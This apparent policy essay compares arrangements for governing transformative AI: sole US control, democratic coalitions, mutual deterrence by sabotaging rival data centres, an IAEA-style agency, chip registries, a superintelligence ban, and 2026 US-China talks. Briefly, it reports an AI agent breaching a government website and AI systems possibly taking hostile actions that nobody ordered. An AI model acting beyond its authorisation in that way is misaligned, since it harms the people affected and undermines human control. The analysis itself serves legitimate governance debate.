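| Nobody, through a ban | Every state able to break the ban | Little, if inspection works | A secret project with no lawful competitor |

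Governments can combine these approaches. In 2026, private firms built most frontier AI under national law, and the United States kept the best chips from China, which was building its own.

### One state

A single holder of transformative AI could end the race to develop it. With no rival close behind, the holder could test a system for months before using it and stop anyone else from building something more dangerous. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made a more modest case for American leadership in November 2026, when he called a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to the Taiwanese report *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* (UDN).

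Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has described how such a lead might end peacefully. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on their own AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. A government facing certain defeat might accept. But the commitment problem remains, and a government that expected the United States to break the deal would do better to sabotage the American project before the offer came.

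Gwern asks advocates of a race what the winner does next. A successful American project would show other countries that the technology was possible and reveal much about how to build it, so it could start the race it was meant to win. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced this question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival projects. He also rejects the reply that the AI will think of something. A more capable AI does not help if the government is unwilling to carry out any of the workable plans. Such a system might find an option that nobody has considered, but a government can hardly rely on that.

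One possible answer to Gwern is to contain the rival and verify that it has stopped. Being first would not be enough, because if China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, the United States would be in danger however good its own system was. The United States would have to keep China below certain capabilities indefinitely and confirm that China had no secret project. Researchers have done little work on how to prove that a country is not developing something.

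This answer weakens the case for racing. If inspectors could verify a Chinese halt after an American victory, they could probably also verify a halt by both countries beforehand. The United States would then need to win the race only if China would refuse to halt on equal terms but would give in to a stronger opponent.

A single Chinese holder would face Gwern's question too, with weaker constraints at home on whatever answer its leaders chose.

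### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing. Amodei compared the offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped for "an 'eternal 1991'", with democracies permanently ahead (quoted in Amadori and colleagues).

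He added limits in his 2026 essays. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, still argued for arming democracies with AI, but not in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. It ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and warned that AI companies, including his own, might abuse their power. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was also calling for global cooperation on the speed of development. His company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to be cautious about the part of his argument he has not changed.

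Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced models together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked and eventually merge the remaining projects into it. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate, safer and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Allies would join partly because they could not otherwise get enough chips.

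Joint control helps because one bad government can't act alone. Suppose that five governments share a system, that any important use needs the consent of three, and that each government has a 20 per cent chance of coming under leaders who would abuse it. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least three come under such leaders is about 6 per cent, less than a third of the risk if one government controlled the system. These numbers are only illustrative. In practice the risks are linked, because a bad American government could put pressure on the other four.

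The main difficulty is that the United States would supply most of the money and computing power. In 2026 its government threatened allies with tariffs over Greenland and temporarily cut their citizens off from Anthropic's best models. A committee vote would not have protected them. Allies would have a real veto only if they held something the US government could not bypass, such as part of the key needed to run the model, or data centres on their own soil.

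Although a coalition of equals protects its members from one another, it doesn't protect outsiders. The five governments in the example might agree to take advantage of everyone else, so a Nigerian would have less reason than a Canadian to prefer the coalition to a single state.

### Rival states that deter one another

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not rely on anyone's good intentions. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

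1. One state begins a project that could give it a decisive lead, or that might escape its control.
2. Its rivals find out and see a threat to their survival in either case.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks that spoil the training and, if those fail, by physically attacking its data centres.
4. The state expects this and doesn't start the project, or proceeds only in ways that its rivals can accept.

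Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter one another, because data centres are easy to damage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments state clearly what they would do at each stage of a crisis, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Deterrence therefore also needs some verification, since states would otherwise have to guess what their rivals are doing.

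Deterrence by sabotage is harder than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because it depends on early warning. A country with nuclear submarines can retaliate after a surprise attack, but sabotage has to happen before the rival's system is finished. If a project makes its crucial advance through better methods instead of a larger data centre, spies may notice too late. A government that knows this may attack on weak evidence, and bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

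The threat also probably does not work yet. Several American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, which suggests they do not expect China to sabotage them for it.

A false alarm could start without a human decision. Australia's government disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its websites. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) points out that AI systems might therefore take hostile actions that no politician had ordered. If a Chinese AI agent entered an American training system on its own during a crisis, officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or the start of sabotage.

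Besides deterrence between great powers, the strategy aims to keep chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", whom Hendrycks and colleagues define as terrorist groups and "small pariah states". The great powers would track chips, guard weights against theft and require companies to block malicious users. The strategy treats China as a competitor to deter and North Korea as a rogue to exclude. This division resembles Rotberg's, in which a great power cannot be a rogue.

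The difference has a practical basis, because only a threat of sabotage can restrain a country that can make its own chips. A country's size is also easier to observe than its virtue. But the word "pariah" doesn't specify who decides which small states to exclude, and the US record with Pakistan and Cuba suggests that friendship with Washington would count for a lot. The strategy would work just as well if the great powers applied a published test, such as whether a country lets inspectors trace its chips.

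### An international body

An international body could build AI or check what others build. A body that built AI would be closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, but it would have transformative AI itself, so everyone would need to trust the people who ran it. Belfield proposes the more modest kind, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. It would help countries share research and benefits, set rules for training the most capable models, and monitor whether national regulators enforced them. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would start by testing models and later carry out trial inspections of data centres.

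A second agreement would give countries a reason to take part by allowing only states with a certified system of regulation to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said, and later chips might contain hardware that reports their location. Belfield calls this a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. One improvement on the nuclear treaty is that any country could qualify for chips by changing its rules, whereas no new country can meet the nuclear treaty's cutoff date.

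The supply of chips makes such a scheme plausible. Belfield reports that each of the goods the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement.

However, their power over China is shrinking. China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought the country was probably many years behind. A country that does not want foreign chips loses little by staying outside the agreement, so the offer is a stronger incentive now than it will be later.

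Enforcement against the United States would be harder still. An agency might report that an American laboratory had broken the rules, but the US government could ignore the report unless Taiwan, the Netherlands and others stopped supplying chips and equipment. Those countries depend on American protection and might not dare. States could also bargain over exceptions, as the nuclear suppliers did for India. Belfield accepts that these institutions might take decades to build, as the nuclear ones did, but some people building AI expect to need them within a few years.

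### Private firms under law

The case for leaving AI with private companies is that none of them commands an army and no government owns them. In 2026 the American version of this arrangement allowed a company to refuse the Pentagon's terms and a judge to protect it. Belfield sets out how the law could become stricter as AI becomes more capable:

- Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, and later need its approval, as they do for rocket launches.
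- They would disclose how they protect their models from theft, and eventually meet fixed standards.
- Large data centres would report how customers use them, and inspectors could check.
- Independent testers would examine each model, and regulators could refuse to let the company release it.

These rules usually apply once a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The 758 chips that a Chinese customer may rent abroad without triggering the American licence rule would need more than ten years. The threshold therefore covers only a few very large companies. Belfield acknowledges that it would become less useful if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less computing power.

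Inspectors could also check for secret training without reading anyone's data. Under one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return the answer in time may be in use for work its owner has not declared.

Security is a serious weakness, because the legal owner of a stolen AI model no longer decides who may use it. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection for AI models. In 2024 no company met even the third, so not only a foreign intelligence service but also insiders or a criminal gang might have been able to steal a model.

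A government can also repeal its own rules. Belfield built on regulations that included President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked four months after the paper appeared. The companies' 2026 accord with the White House was voluntary. Under this arrangement, people abroad therefore have to trust the American government almost as much as if it owned the companies, although independent firms make it harder for a president to act in secret.

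### Nobody

Andrea Miotti wants an international ban on superintelligence. He runs the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote the paper by Amadori and colleagues. In the online magazine Persuasion, he argues that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, and that research on control is falling further behind. If he is right, it does not matter which state builds the system. A ban would also protect every country from a rival's decisive lead, so even governments that distrust one another would have reason to join.

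Miotti thinks outsiders could detect violations. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

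Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not what its chips are doing. Governments would also have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it. They could forbid training runs above a certain size, but Miotti says in Persuasion that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years. A ban on large training runs might therefore only delay superintelligence, unless it also restricted research or chip-making. The delay could still be very valuable if scientists used it to learn how to control AI.

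A ban also rewards successful cheating, because if every other country had stopped, a secret project would face no competitors and could gain the lead that the ban was meant to prevent. Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons and deterred one another. The bans on biological and chemical weapons are closer precedents. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous programme. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons did have inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, although Syria had hidden some of its weapons.

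Support for a ban on superintelligence crosses party lines in the United States. In 2025 Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for one. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence. He asked researchers to change course but did not call for a ban. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and demanded a ban.

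### How trustworthy a sole holder would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much the choice between sole and shared control depends on trust. All the values here are invented for illustration. Suppose that sole control by one state is worth +100 if the state proves trustworthy and −200 if it does not. Shared control is worth 40, because delay and deadlock waste some of the benefits. If *p* is the chance that the sole holder is trustworthy, sole control is worth:

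100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200

Sole control is worth more than shared control, valued at 40, only if *p* is above 240 ÷ 300, or 80 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 90 per cent values sole control at 70 and prefers it. If the state's conduct persuades them to lower that estimate to 75 per cent, the value of sole control falls to 25 and they should prefer shared control, even if they still think this state is the most trustworthy in the world.

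The earlier figures for American constraints fall on both sides of the threshold. If constraints have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the United States has a 91 per cent chance of going 20 years without abusing a lead. At 3 per cent a year, the chance is 77 per cent. For a foreigner whom American courts protect only a quarter as well, it is about 60 per cent even at the 1 per cent rate.

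People dispute every value in the calculation:

- If abuse of a decisive lead might last for ever, −200 is too mild. At −1,000 the threshold rises to about 95 per cent.
- Someone who expects an international body to achieve nothing might value shared control at 0, which lowers the threshold to 67 per cent. Someone who expects it to work well might say 70, which raises it to 90 per cent.
- Miotti would reject the +100, because he thinks that even a well-meaning holder would lose control of the system.

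The calculation also assumes that a state can simply choose shared control, but a worse rival might take sole control while the others negotiate. Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of being trustworthy, so that its sole control is worth 300 × 0.2 − 200 = −140. If seeking shared control carries a 30 per cent chance of that outcome, its expected value is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−140) = −14. Sole control by the better state is then preferable if *p* exceeds 62 per cent.

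| Chance that the rival gets there first | Threshold if the rival is 20% likely to be trustworthy | Threshold if the rival is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 74% | 77% |
| 30% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |

When responsible and rogue states become harder to tell apart, the case for sole control can therefore weaken in two ways. This lowers *p* for the state that hoped to lead, and if the rival also looks less bad than before, it raises the threshold that *p* has to reach. If the states are harder to tell apart only because the leading state has become worse, the threshold doesn't change.

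The table overstates the case for sole control because it assumes that a state that races will win. If the rival would still win 20 per cent of the time, the threshold in the 62 per cent case rises to about 73 per cent.

### How far the US–China dialogue has got

The value of shared control depends on what the United States and China would agree to. Their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of nuclear command. The Trump administration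 then showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

The two governments held a first round of new talks in September 2026, led by Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. When Xi visited Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November. ChinaTechNews quotes the two official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They are almost identical, except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

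On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

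In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, or it might have nothing to pass on. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be, and perhaps assign technical staff to the job. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

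Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

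The governments set 27 November for the next round and prepared it through their trade talks, according to the United Daily News of Taiwan. Using the trade talks may help, since Bessent and He already know each other and can trade concessions. But it also ties safety to the dispute over chips, which derailed the talks in 2024. China's commerce ministry said the American chip rules of November broke the presidents' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. The rules could hurt China, because one American think tank had expected it to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

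On 24 November, Beijing nevertheless extended its suspension of some export controls on critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as a decision to keep the trade truce for now. It also reports that the presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

So far the two countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other. A warning channel could keep an accident from starting a war, which would make deterrence safer. But it does not limit what either country may build, and neither has offered to let the other inspect anything. An international body or a ban would require both limits and inspections.

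### What middle powers propose

Countries that are rich or populous but not close to leading in AI have the most to gain from shared control, and they have tried several ways to get it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies. This coalition is meant to make its members less dependent on Washington, whereas Amodei's and Belfield's coalitions would strengthen an American lead.

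Other states have worked through the UN. In 2025 Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. Neither can inspect a laboratory or forbid a model. They could still give smaller countries an independent account of the risks, and an inspectorate would need a similar account before it could set rules.

Persuasion reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction and have called for binding limits, up to a ban. They are individual members of parliament, and neither government has adopted the policy.

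A few middle powers have more leverage than these proposals use. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines, which make advanced chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the essential chemicals. Together, they could demand that both the United States and China accept inspections in return for supplies. But the United States protects all three militarily, the Netherlands through NATO. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. Middle powers could use their leverage more safely while the United States and China are close in AI capability, because each would fear losing its suppliers to the other.
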